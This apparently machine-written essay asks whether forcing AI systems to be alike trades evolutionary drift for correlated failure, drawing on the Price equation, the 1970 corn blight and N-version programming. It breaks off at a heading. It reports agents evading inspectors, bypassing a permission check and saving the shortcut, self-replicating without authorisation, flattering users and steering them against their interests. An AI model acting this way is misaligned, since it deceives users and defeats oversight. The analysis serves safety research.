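# The trade between evolutionary drift and shared failure when AI systems are made more alike

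## The proposal to make AI systems more alike, and its possible cost

A government that regulates AI could approve one model for its hospitals, banks and power companies and forbid anyone to modify it. Or it could approve twenty competing models and let developers and customers adapt them. If it approves twenty, developers will build next year's versions on the models that win customers, and after several rounds the surviving models may have habits that nobody asked for, such as flattering users or hiding mistakes. The reason to approve only one is to avoid this. But that model will have flaws, as every model does, and each flaw will be present in every hospital, bank and power company at the same time.

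The supposed trade is that cutting variation (differences among AI systems in traits such as goals, habits or weaknesses) reduces the danger of selective drift but increases the danger of correlated failure. Selective drift is a gradual change in a population's traits because some variants get copied or kept more than others. It differs from the "genetic drift" of biology, which is change by chance. AI populations can also change by chance, when only a few lineages happen to survive, and this is called chance drift. A lineage is a model together with the copies and modified versions descended from it. Correlated failure means that systems fail together more often than they would if each failed independently.

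The population of AI systems is large but comes from few sources. As of late 2026, a handful of companies build the most capable models, each model runs as a very large number of copies, and more than a billion people use AI.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The worry about drift rests on an old observation that nothing in Darwin's theory is specific to living things. In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced the theory to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and fitness, the rate at which an individual contributes to later generations, is heritable, meaning that parents pass it to their offspring at least in part. Lewontin wrote of these principles, "While they hold, a population will undergo evolutionary change." He specified no mechanism of inheritance, and counted cultural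 transmission as well as genes.

One of Lewontin's examples uses RNA molecules rather than organisms. Spiegelman and colleagues had put RNA in a test tube with an enzyme that copies it, and copying errors produced variants. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, the ordinary molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant variant took 2.0. If the two started in equal numbers and had enough raw material, the resistant variant would outnumber the ordinary molecule by more than a thousand to one within 45 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minutes, so their proportions would have stayed the same because the variation between them made no difference to copying.

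*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applied the conditions for natural selection to AI under the names variation, retention and differential fitness. AI agents can vary in their goals, their models of the world and how well they plan. Users add to this variation through the instructions they give. In one of Hendrycks's illustrative stories, companies tell their agents not to break the law, but a few less scrupulous companies tell theirs not to get caught breaking it.

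Retention means that each generation resembles the one before. Developers customise an existing model or imitate a successful one, and even when they train a new model from scratch they reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked last time. Retention is a slightly weaker requirement than Lewontin's third principle, because it requires only that successive versions be similar, not that success itself carry over. For example, if a model spread because it was cheap, a more expensive successor could resemble it without being as successful.

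Differential fitness means that some variants spread more than others. A model that is useful will spread, but so will a model that only appears useful, and this is where the worry gets its force. Hendrycks expects the agent with the looser instruction to do better on the whole than the law-abiding one, because it has every option the other has and a few more. Nobody needs to intend the result. (The Price equation, an accounting identity for how the average of a trait changes, gives all this a mathematical form.)

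In a 1985 restatement, reprinted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin called the three conditions "necessary as well as sufficient". If he is right, removing any one of them stops selection, so a regulator can look for the one that is easiest to remove. Retention looks impossible to remove, because easy, exact copying is much of what makes software useful. Equalising fitness would mean preventing customers from acting on a preference for one model over another. That leaves variation, where inspectors could at least try to enforce a rule against modified versions.

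Removing competition instead of making AI systems more alike might not prevent natural selection. Hendrycks writes that natural selection depends on competition, and that unprecedented global coordination could thwart it. But on Lewontin's account, selection can happen without competition for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still comes to make up most of the population. The same could happen with twenty models in a market with room for all of them.

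### What people have actually proposed

Since 2023 the worry has become more specific, because researchers now expect AI systems to design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) is a first attempt to adapt the mathematics of biological evolution to such systems, whose traits spread according to how well they design and propagate descendants. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their main recommendation is that the reproduction of AI systems must stay under "absolute and complete" central human control.

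That demand concerns who may copy, and a controller with such powers could license twenty designs as easily as one. Other recommendations are even further from requiring uniformity. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, would require developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records of every adapter, merge, memory state and system prompt. They would also require agent variants to be signed and revocable, which assumes that there will be variants. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, suggest safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. The regulator's single approved model is therefore an extreme case. Still, central control over copying would make uniformity easy to impose, and an official who feared drift would have a reason to do so.

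Boudry, in a commentary on *Evolvable AI*, agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but thought the paper overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoked the precautionary principle, which holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, lack of certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This gives some support for regulating soon, but it does not help a regulator choose between one model and twenty. If every hospital and power company relied on the same model, they could all fail at once, and that damage could be serious and irreversible too.

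### Both halves in one paragraph

Hendrycks had already set down both sides of the trade in a single paragraph, without presenting it as a trade. Hendrycks cites Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, describing the rate of adaptation as "directly proportional to the variation". On this reading, halving the variation halves the rate of adaptation. (The theorem concerns only heritable variation in fitness, so differences that have no effect on copying do not count.) Hendrycks adds that in a changing world variation reduces vulnerability, limits cascading errors and adds robustness "by decorrelating risks". Farmers plant several kinds of seed so that one disease cannot destroy the whole field, and investors hold more than one stock.

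Hendrycks wanted to persuade readers here that the first of the three conditions, variation, would hold. He argued that the world should expect a varied population of AI systems because varied populations do better. He added that different customers want different things and that several models pooling their answers are more accurate than one. His argument included no proposal to suppress variation.

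The paper tells a story about a world with one AI design. A laboratory called OpenMind finds the recipe for human-level AI and sells it to everyone at a reasonable price. Because its researchers are trustworthy, nearly all the AI in the world reflects good intentions. Hendrycks calls this the optimistic story and thinks it highly improbable. He writes that the best defence against a selfish AI system may instead be a coalition of AI systems with differing objectives, which together restrain any member that tries to seize power. It is hard to see how such a coalition would work if all its members had the same defect.

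The resilience in Hendrycks's paragraph belongs to the AI population, which will as a result "tend to propagate itself more". A hospital wants that sort of resilience in its diagnostic tools, but a government trying to shut down a population of misbehaving agents does not.

### How alike is "alike"?

Two AI systems can be the same in stronger or weaker senses, and an argument that holds for one sense may not hold for another.

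The strongest version of the proposal would use identical copies. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2024), said that every server running a given Claude model loads the same unchanging file and runs the same software. Two copies of one file can still behave differently if their operators give them different instructions, memories and tools. Rana and Singh count such additions as heritable if they persist, so a ban on altered models would leave some variation in place.

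The next case is modified versions of one base model, which developers make by training it further on their own data (fine-tuning) or merging it with another model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. As expected, models from the same family shared more traits than models from different families. More surprisingly, two "siblings", or models made from the same parent, tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. Laufer and colleagues attribute this to mutations that are fast and directed, unlike the random mutations of biology. If many developers push the same base model in the same direction, the versions can stay similar to one another while they all move away from the original.

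Models from different developers are the least alike, and are probably what most people imagine when they hear "twenty competing models". But Hendrycks's point about retention applies across companies as well as within them. Developers training a new model reuse methods and data that worked before, and some of these will be other people's. To that extent, the models are still vulnerable to a common cause, which is a single fault, input or event that makes several systems fail at once.

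So the regulator has more than two options. It could approve twenty developers and forbid anyone from modifying their models. It could also approve one base model and allow a thousand modified versions. Selection would then have plenty of variation to act on, but every version would inherit any flaws in the base model.

### Corn and Windows

The word monoculture comes from farming. In AI, it means that many users or institutions depend on the same system, or on systems built from the same parts. The definition includes shared parts largely because of the 1970 American corn blight, which struck different hybrids that shared a genetic trait making them vulnerable.

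Seed companies had adopted a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which made hybrid seed more efficient to produce. By 1970 almost all the hybrid corn in the United States had it, according to *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens*. A new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight was exceptionally virulent on plants with that trait. According to Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, the new race was discovered in the Philippines in 1961 and first appeared in the Corn Belt in 1969. The epidemic that followed destroyed about 15% of the crop and cost $1.0 billion in the dollars of the time. Average yield fell 16% from the year before, and Pataky, of the University of Illinois, attributes most of that fall to the epidemic.

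Farmers could not easily have told from a seed catalogue how genetically similar their crops were. *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* recounts that in 1979 Mooney, a critic of the seed companies, complained that the many brand names had "disguised the fundamental genetic uniformity" of the seed. A regulator who counted approved AI models by their labels could also mistake a variety of names for a variety of systems. The usual remedy is forced diversity, which means requiring different methods, data or designs rather than just having separate teams and hoping that they diverge.

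A 2024 reassessment, *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, disputes the textbook lesson that breeders made a grievous error by ignoring the dangers of uniformity. It accepts the scale of the loss (about 16% of the crop, or some $8 billion in current terms) but argues that the epidemic was an unusual and unlucky consequence of a real technical advance, and that it lasted only one year. That complaint seems fair. Growers presumably benefited from efficient seed in the years before 1970, and an estimate of what uniformity cost them should include what it saved them.

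Computer security specialists adopted the word "monoculture" around the turn of the century. Its best-known use is in *CyberInsecurity* (2003), a report by Geer, Pfleeger and five other security specialists on the world's dependence on Microsoft. Geer later wrote, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, that Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use it, at a 1997 workshop. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. *CyberInsecurity* argued that the NIMDA and Slammer worms spread as fast as they did because their makers could count on nearly every computer having the same vulnerabilities.

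*CyberInsecurity* distinguishes redundancy from diversification. A backup generator protects a hospital against a random fault in the main one, but a backup computer that shares the main computer's vulnerability does not protect a company against an attack that can reach both. Only a different kind of computer helps against such an attack. The equivalent for AI is portfolio diversity, which means spreading a function over several designs chosen because they fail in different circumstances.

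The trade association that published Geer and colleagues had been warning about software monopolies since the Microsoft antitrust case of the 1990s, although both sides said that the authors reached their views independently. In Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, an analyst named Gartenberg immediately objected that attackers go after any popular system, that Macintosh users had plenty of viruses when Apple's market share was in double digits, and that the weak point was how interconnected the machines were. He may well be right about the number of attacks, but this does not show that each attack would reach as many machines if systems were more diverse. Some of the AI failures that people worry about also need no attacker. An AI model that misreads a certain kind of X-ray will misread it in every hospital that uses the model. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's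 later formal model of monoculture, in which employers share a hiring algorithm, does not involve an attacker either.

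## How much evolutionary drift a cut in variation prevents

A regulator who approves one AI model instead of twenty hopes to reduce selective drift, and the Price equation offers a way to estimate the reduction. The equation, which George Price derived around 1970, splits any change in the average of a trait into a part that comes from selection, which requires variation, and a part that comes from everything else, which doesn't.

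### The Price equation term by term

The equation compares two groups, which biologists call parents and offspring. For AI, the parents could be the agents in use this year, and the offspring could be the copies and modified versions in use next year. Write z for the amount of a trait that a parent has, w for the parent's fitness (here, the number of offspring it leaves) and Δz for the difference between the parent and its offspring. A bar over a letter means an average over all the parents, and so does E. Then:

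change in z̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring and negative if they tend to leave fewer. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) calls this part of the change "selection". The remaining part, "transmission", is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. If every copy is exact, transmission is zero.

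Price also showed that the covariance equals the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. This holds even if the true relationship is not a straight line. The slope is roughly how much extra copying goes with one more unit of the trait, and the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Selection therefore stops if either the slope or the variance is zero, and a regulator who approves a single unmodified model is trying to make the variance zero.

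The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. A regulator, though, also needs to know the slope. Hendrycks argues that deceptive and power-seeking agents will spread, which implies a positive slope for those traits, but gives no number for it.

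### A worked example

Suppose half the AI agents in a population put their own continued use ahead of the user's interests in 10% of tasks, for instance by advising the user against switching to a better product. The other half do this in 30% of tasks. Agents in the first group leave an average of 1.0 copies each in the next round. Those in the second group leave 1.2 because they lose fewer customers.

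The trait averages 20% and fitness averages 1.1. The covariance is the average of fitness times trait, minus the product of the two averages: (1.0 × 10 + 1.2 × 30)/2 − 1.1 × 20 = 1. Dividing by the average fitness gives 0.91, so one round of selection moves the trait's average from 20% to about 20.9%.

Now suppose inspectors narrow the range, so that half the agents are at 15% and half at 25%, with fitness of 1.05 and 1.15. The covariance falls to 0.25 and the rise to about 0.23 points. The slope is unchanged (each extra point of the trait still brings 0.01 extra copies), but halving the gap between the two kinds cuts the drift to a quarter, because the variance depends on the square of the gap and drops from 100 to 25.

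That is a good result for the regulator, but it depends on the slope staying the same. Customers might stay with whichever product is harder to leave, however small the difference. Fitness could then remain at 1.0 and 1.2 after the narrowing, and the average would rise by 0.45 points, half as much as before the narrowing. Even if the slope stays the same, the relative benefit shrinks with time. After twelve rounds the average would be about 28% in the wide population and 22.5% in the narrow one, so the narrow population would have drifted nearly a third as far. By then the 30% agents would make up about nine tenths of the wide population, leaving little variation for selection to act on.

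This kind of selection only changes the proportions of existing variants, so the average cannot rise above 30% in the wide population or 25% in the narrow one unless something produces a more extreme agent. A regulator might reasonably care more about lowering that maximum than about slowing the rise toward it.

### What Fisher's theorem covers

Hendrycks cited Fisher's fundamental theorem for the claim that adaptation is proportional to variation. The selection term becomes Fisher's theorem when the trait is fitness itself, because the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance. Fisher counted only the additive genetic part of that variance, which comes from adding up the average effect of each gene. In the worked example, the kind of agent plays the role of a gene and the variance in fitness is 0.01, so one round of selection raises average fitness by 0.01/1.1, from 1.1 to about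 1.109.

*Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) explains that Fisher divided the change in average fitness into two parts, and that his theorem concerns only the first. The first part comes from changes in how common each gene is, with each gene's average effect on fitness held fixed. The second comes from changes in those effects as the environment and the mix of other genes change. In 1941 Fisher said emphatically that he had never written about the evolution of average fitness, and wondered why the geneticist Sewall Wright kept reading the theorem that way. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* makes the same distinction. Because a variance cannot be negative, selection on its own can only improve fitness, but the theorem does not cover the total change.

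In a market with a fixed number of customers, an agent can gain one only by taking it from another agent, so the average number of copies per agent stays at one. Fisher's theorem still holds. Selection pushes average fitness up in every round in which fitness varies, but tougher competition pushes it down by the same amount.

A more practical limit for a regulator is that variance in fitness can come from anything that affects copying. Suppose agents differ in price and, independently, in honesty, and both affect how many customers they win. A rule that made all agents cost the same would reduce the variance in fitness, and so slow adaptation in Fisher's sense, but it would not slow a drift towards dishonesty. To prevent drift in a trait, the regulator has to reduce variation in that trait or in a trait correlated with it.

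### What uniformity does not stop

So far every copy has been exact. Suppose instead that the developer retrains all the agents on customers' ratings after each round, and that this raises every agent's figure by one point. The transmission term is then 1, however varied the population is.

| Population | Change from selection | Change from retraining | Average after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
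| Half at 10%, half at 30% | +0.91 | +1.00 | 21.9% |
| Half at 15%, half at 25% | +0.23 | +1.00 | 21.2% |
| All at 20% | 0 | +1.00 | 21.0% |

The identical agents undergo no selection, but retraining moves them further in one round than selection moved the most varied population. After twelve rounds they would be at 32%, above the maximum that selection alone could have reached.

Retraining can also work in the regulator's favor. If it lowered every agent's figure by one point instead, it would more than cancel the 0.91 points that selection adds, even in the population with the most variation. A developer who can measure the trait and correct it in each generation does not need to make agents uniform to keep the average down.

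Much of the speed that AI evolution could reach comes from how traits are passed on. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, AI systems will be able to pass on traits they acquire during use, and to improve by design rather than wait for useful random mutations. Both allow offspring to differ from their parents even if the parents are all alike.

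Selection can also continue inside a single approved system. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses the workaround without saving it. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and uses the skill again, and a later model trained on that work may inherit the shortcut. The variation is among possible updates, and the test that scores them determines which are selected. If the score counts finished tasks but not permission violations, selection will keep favouring the shortcut. A regulator who looked only at the deployed copies could find that they were all identical and all getting worse.

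Whether a change counts as selection or transmission depends partly on which things selection is taken to compare, a set Gardner calls the "arena of selection". The saved shortcut counts as transmission if the arena is the agents now in use, but as selection if the arena is the updates that a developer considered. Approving one model removes the variance among deployed models, but the developer still tries out many candidates for next year's model and keeps the ones that score best, and rival developers still compete to have theirs approved next time.

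The history of web browsers suggests that one product's dominance does not end competition. Hendrycks recounts that Microsoft required Internet Explorer for access to certain websites and kept users from removing it, but people left it anyway as it fell behind. Microsoft released the final version in 2022 and moved on to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. A regulator has stronger powers than Microsoft had and could keep an old model in use by law, though the disadvantages of doing so would grow as better models appeared.

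Copies also may not stay identical after release. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one uninterrupted run. Copies of such an agent working for different customers could soon behave differently. If customers or developers then copied the most successful ones, along with their memories, the population would again have heritable variation. Rana and Singh therefore want regulators to assess the whole system around a model, including whether changes persist and whether anything selects among them.

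### Fewer lineages, more luck

Reducing the number of lineages also increases chance drift. Gardner separates luck from selection by defining fitness as an expected value, an average over everything that might happen to a parent. Two models with the same prospects therefore have the same fitness, even if one then disappears because its developer loses a lawsuit.

Suppose ten models are at 10% and ten are at 30%, all are equally likely to fail, and half of the twenty fail for reasons unrelated to the trait. The survivors' average will typically differ from 20% by about 2.3 points. With a hundred models, the typical difference is one point. With two models, one of which fails, it is always ten points, which is a larger change than selection produced in twelve rounds of the worked example.

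The regulator's choice can have the same effect. If it cannot measure the trait, picking one model from the original population is equally likely to give 10% or 30%. A regulator with good tests could pick a 10% model and gain ten points immediately, but that gain would come from the tests and from having different models to choose from. Uniformity would then preserve the result, good or bad, until the model was retrained or replaced.

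### Breeders, and agents that evade them

The Price equation applies regardless of who selects, but who selects affects which traits spread. *Evolvable AI*, published by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in April 2026, therefore distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans select, from ecosystem scenarios, in which nobody does. Humans still select in the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the paper's examples. It keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to write a new version of one of them, and tests the result on coding benchmarks that its designers chose. Nobody selected in Tierra, an older digital world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved there, followed by others that exploited those parasites.

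According to the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend central control of reproduction, and they think it has to be complete because any gap favours whatever can get through. Antibiotics, for example, kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply.

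For example, suppose that one agent in a thousand can evade inspectors, and that all survivors copy at the same rate. If the inspectors delete half of the agents they can find, the evaders' share of the population roughly doubles, to 0.2%. If they delete 99%, the evaders' share rises to about 9%, and a second such round raises it to 91%. Most of the agents left to rebuild the far smaller population are then ones that inspectors cannot find, even though the stricter inspections did not create any evaders.

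A ban on modified models would be an imperfect control of this kind. Customers want models that suit their own work, so someone will gain from modifying them, and the modifications that last will be those that inspectors miss. For example, inspectors can easily check whether a model's main file has changed, but may find it harder to check everything the model has stored in memory. The ban could leave a population of models that looks uniform but still varies in ways that affect copying. This is not a reason to give up on inspection, but a regulator cannot assume that variance has disappeared because it no longer sees it.

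### Are AI systems like domesticated animals?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that this is little help in predicting which traits will evolve. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet many breeds are meek because breeders have spent many generations killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from reproducing. In their view, selfish creatures are produced by blind selection, in which no intelligent agent decides who reproduces.

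They borrow from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. They argue that AI development is only weakly Darwinian because engineers choose changes with some foresight, often make large leaps instead of small adjustments, and take ideas from rival lineages. If this is right, there is less blind selection to prevent, and suppressing variation prevents correspondingly little drift.

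Reducing variation might even do harm. Much of Boudry and Friederich's argument concerns the sign of the covariance between the trait and fitness in the Price equation. If customers and regulators punish agents that put their own use first, the 30% agents might have a fitness of 1.0 and the 10% agents 1.2. One round of selection would then lower the average by 0.91 points. Narrowing the range to 15% and 25% would reduce this improvement to 0.23 points. If retraining also pushed every agent up by one point, the wide population would end the round at 20.1%. A population that a regulator had required to be identical would end it at 21%, because selection would have no variation to act on.

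Which sign is more realistic depends partly on whether customers can detect the trait. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation, which became safer under fierce competition. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Passengers hear about it when a plane is destroyed, but customers may never learn that an AI agent talked them out of a better product. They can't select against the trait if they don't notice it, and they may even reward it if the agent seems helpful.

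Boudry's description of current AI suggests that the direction of selection differs from trait to trait. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry writes that pressure from companies, regulators and consumers produces obedient and cooperative systems, "even to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic." Domestication has apparently selected against disobedience and for flattery. Flattery is very different from the power-hungry AI that Boudry and Friederich doubt, but it is the kind of unrequested habit that a regulator might hope to prevent. Boudry would attribute it to human incentives, like the addictiveness of cigarettes, rather than to blind evolution. That seems right, but the arithmetic is the same either way.

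Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection among lineages plays a smaller role when developers copy a successful feature from a rival. This is also less reassuring than it seems, because the feature still spreads, and probably faster. Hendrycks gives the example of companies that imitated TikTok by pushing addictive short clips at their users. In the Price equation, the imitators' change would fall under transmission, so a rule limiting the differences between models would not necessarily affect it.

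Müller, Steels and Szathmáry raise a different objection to the comparison with animals. Breeders selected cows for milk and dogs for the look of their fur, and neither trait made the animals harder to control. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may make it harder to control. Boudry answers that chess computers have far surpassed human grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. This shows that greater ability does not always bring disobedience, but it is weaker evidence about agents that write code and operate other computers, because a chess program has no use for anything outside the game.

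They also object that domestication presumes central control, whereas users, hobbyists and competitors can all copy and alter openly available models. Boudry replies that dogs and crops had thousands of independent breeders too, and that breeders with different aims pull in different directions. This argument bears on the supposed trade because it implies that variety among the selectors protects against drift. If half the customers favour the 30% agents and half favour the 10% agents, equally strongly, the covariance across the whole market is zero, even though the agents are as varied as before. The protection fails when nearly all the selectors want the same thing, and most of them probably want a cheap product that is pleasant to use.

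Boudry condensed these arguments into a commentary, and Müller and colleagues replied in July 2026. They argued that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because testers can judge increasingly complex systems only by their behaviour and may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing about genes. Breeders' record is mixed, though, and Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

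The reply also cited research in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. Müller and colleagues grant that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that they could turn a breeder scenario into an ecosystem. Boudry and Friederich had always made an exception for AI that "goes feral", meaning it reproduces without human supervision, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides still disagree about how near that danger is and how bad it would be. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted decades without a catastrophe.

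Uniformity would prevent a great deal of drift in a feral population. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, so natural selection has no new variants to act on. Self-copying AI agents that never changed could still do serious damage, but natural selection would not make them better at evading attempts to stop them. However, a regulator would have the least control over these feral agents. It could enforce uniformity much more easily among the models it licenses and inspects, but it could also correct a harmful trait in those models through retraining or refuse to approve a successor that had it.

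## Why separately built systems still fail together

A regulator who licenses a second developer's model accepts some drift in the hope of fewer simultaneous failures. Suppose one model reads a hospital's X-rays, another checks them, and each misses 1% of tumours. If the misses are independent, both models will miss the same tumour in 0.01% of cases, which is 1% of 1%.

Software engineers relied on the same multiplication of failure probabilities in the 1970s, when they proposed N-version programming. Several teams write a program from one specification without communicating, and a computer runs all N versions side by side and uses the majority's answer. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee showed that the multiplication is wrong even if the teams work in complete isolation.

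### Some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee considered all the programs that a given way of working could produce. For any input x, some fraction θ(x) of those programs fail. They called θ(x) the difficulty of the input, and it is also the chance that the next team's program will fail on x. The average of θ over the inputs that come up in use is p, the failure rate of a typical program.

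Now take two programs from teams that never communicated. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and one failure gives no information about the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of these squares. Since a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

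The p² is what independence would give. A variance cannot be negative, so the true figure is always at least as high, and it equals p² only if every input is exactly as hard as every other. (The variance in the Price equation was among agents. This one is among inputs.)

Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy and cause one program in a thousand to fail, while the other 10% are hard and cause one in ten to fail. A typical program then fails on 1.09% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.012% of inputs, but two separately written programs both fail on 0.10%, more than eight times as many. When one program fails, there is a 92% chance that the input was hard, so the other program's chance of failing rises from 1.09% to 9.2%.

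Separate development still helps a great deal here, because two copies of one program would fail together on the full 1.09% of inputs. But each extra program divides the number of joint failures by only about ten, rather than the 92 expected if failures were independent, because nearly all joint failures are on hard inputs.

How hard an input is depends on the programmers as well as on the input itself. If everyone learned the same wrong formula, the inputs on which it fails are hard, however simple they look. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add that real projects may not reach even the ideal assumed at the start, that two programs fail independently on any given input.

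Copies, however, can do slightly better than the example suggests, because their inputs and internal states are not always identical. Littlewood and colleagues cite Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step and survived 82% of software failures. Copies of an AI model that choose their words partly at random may get a similar benefit, but only for errors the model makes some of the time.

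### Designs that find different inputs hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the result to programs that come from two different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, and

P(both fail) = p_A·p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B. If each method finds a different 10% of inputs hard, and the other figures in the example stay the same, both programs fail on only about 0.002% of inputs, a sixth of the independent rate.

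That result holds only if the two methods have almost no hard inputs in common. If they share half of their hard inputs, joint failure rises back to 0.051%.

| Two programs, each failing on 1.09% of inputs | Both fail |
|---|---|
| Copies of one program | 1.09% |
| Separate teams, same method | 0.10% |
| Two methods with half their hard inputs in common | 0.051% |
| Independent failures | 0.012% |
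| Two methods with no hard inputs in common | 0.002% |

The mathematical case for forced diversity is that if two methods produce equally reliable programs, one program from each will on average do at least as well as two from the same method. The mixed pair will do better than independent failures would predict only if the correlation between the methods' failures is negative. Littlewood and Miller calculated this correlation for two sets of experimental programs and found it positive in one and negative in the other. Littlewood and colleagues described the negative case as rather contrived and saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

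A very different design can also be a bad choice to pair with A if it is much less reliable. Suppose method B's programs fail on half of some 10% of inputs that A finds easy, and on 15% of the inputs that A finds hard. B's worst inputs are ones that A finds easy, but an A program and a B program still fail together on 0.155% of inputs, more than two A programs would.

All of this assumes a system that works if either program works, such as a reactor with two separate shutdown channels. Majority votes are less predictable. Suppose designs A and B both fail on 1% of inputs, B and C on a different 1%, and A and C on a third 1%. Each design fails on 2% of inputs, but the vote fails on 3%. Littlewood and Miller could not find a simple rule for the best mix of methods in a three-way vote.

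### A single number for common causes

The same reasoning applies to machines. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes Hughes's 1987 model of identical components, such as the two pumps of an emergency cooling system. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too.

Engineers who lack the data for such a model often use a simpler one, which assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures, β, has a common cause that also disables the other components. If the remaining failures are independent, two components fail together with probability βp + (1 − β)²p². A β of about 0.08 reproduces the 0.10% in the example above. Littlewood cites a 1981 survey that found actual values between 0.07 and 0.4. With a β of 0.4, the two programs in the example would fail together on 0.44% of inputs, 37 times the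 independent rate.

In the survey's worked example, a system needs two of its three components to work and may fail no more than once in a thousand demands. If failures were independent, each component could fail on 1.8% of demands. With a realistic allowance for common causes, the limit is 0.5%.

Littlewood doubts that β stays fixed as components improve, because developers may be better at removing faults peculiar to one component than faults that several share. The worked example supports this doubt: the chance that a second program fails when the first has failed drops from 9.2% to 4.3% if developers halve the failure rate on hard inputs, but rises to 10% if they instead eliminate failures on easy inputs. A β measured on last year's AI models could therefore be badly wrong for this year's, even if every model has become more reliable.

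### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write programs for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 tests before being accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

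The programs were reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On each of two inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% level, but the evidence was much stronger than that level requires, since the count was a hundred standard deviations too high.

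In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students 3,000 miles apart made the same mistakes. Each program had to detect when three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but can cause errors when a computer rounds its results. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in all, and about half involved more than one program.

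They suggested two explanations for such a high share. Some parts of any problem may simply be harder, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Or programmers may also make many unusual mistakes but catch most of them in testing, so the mistakes that remain are disproportionately the ones everybody makes. If the second explanation is right, testing would tend to raise β, as Littlewood feared.

The extra programs still had some value. On average, a vote among three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with roughly 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one in a million. Some three-program combinations were less reliable than some single programs, so a buyer could not have counted on getting the average result.

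### The dispute

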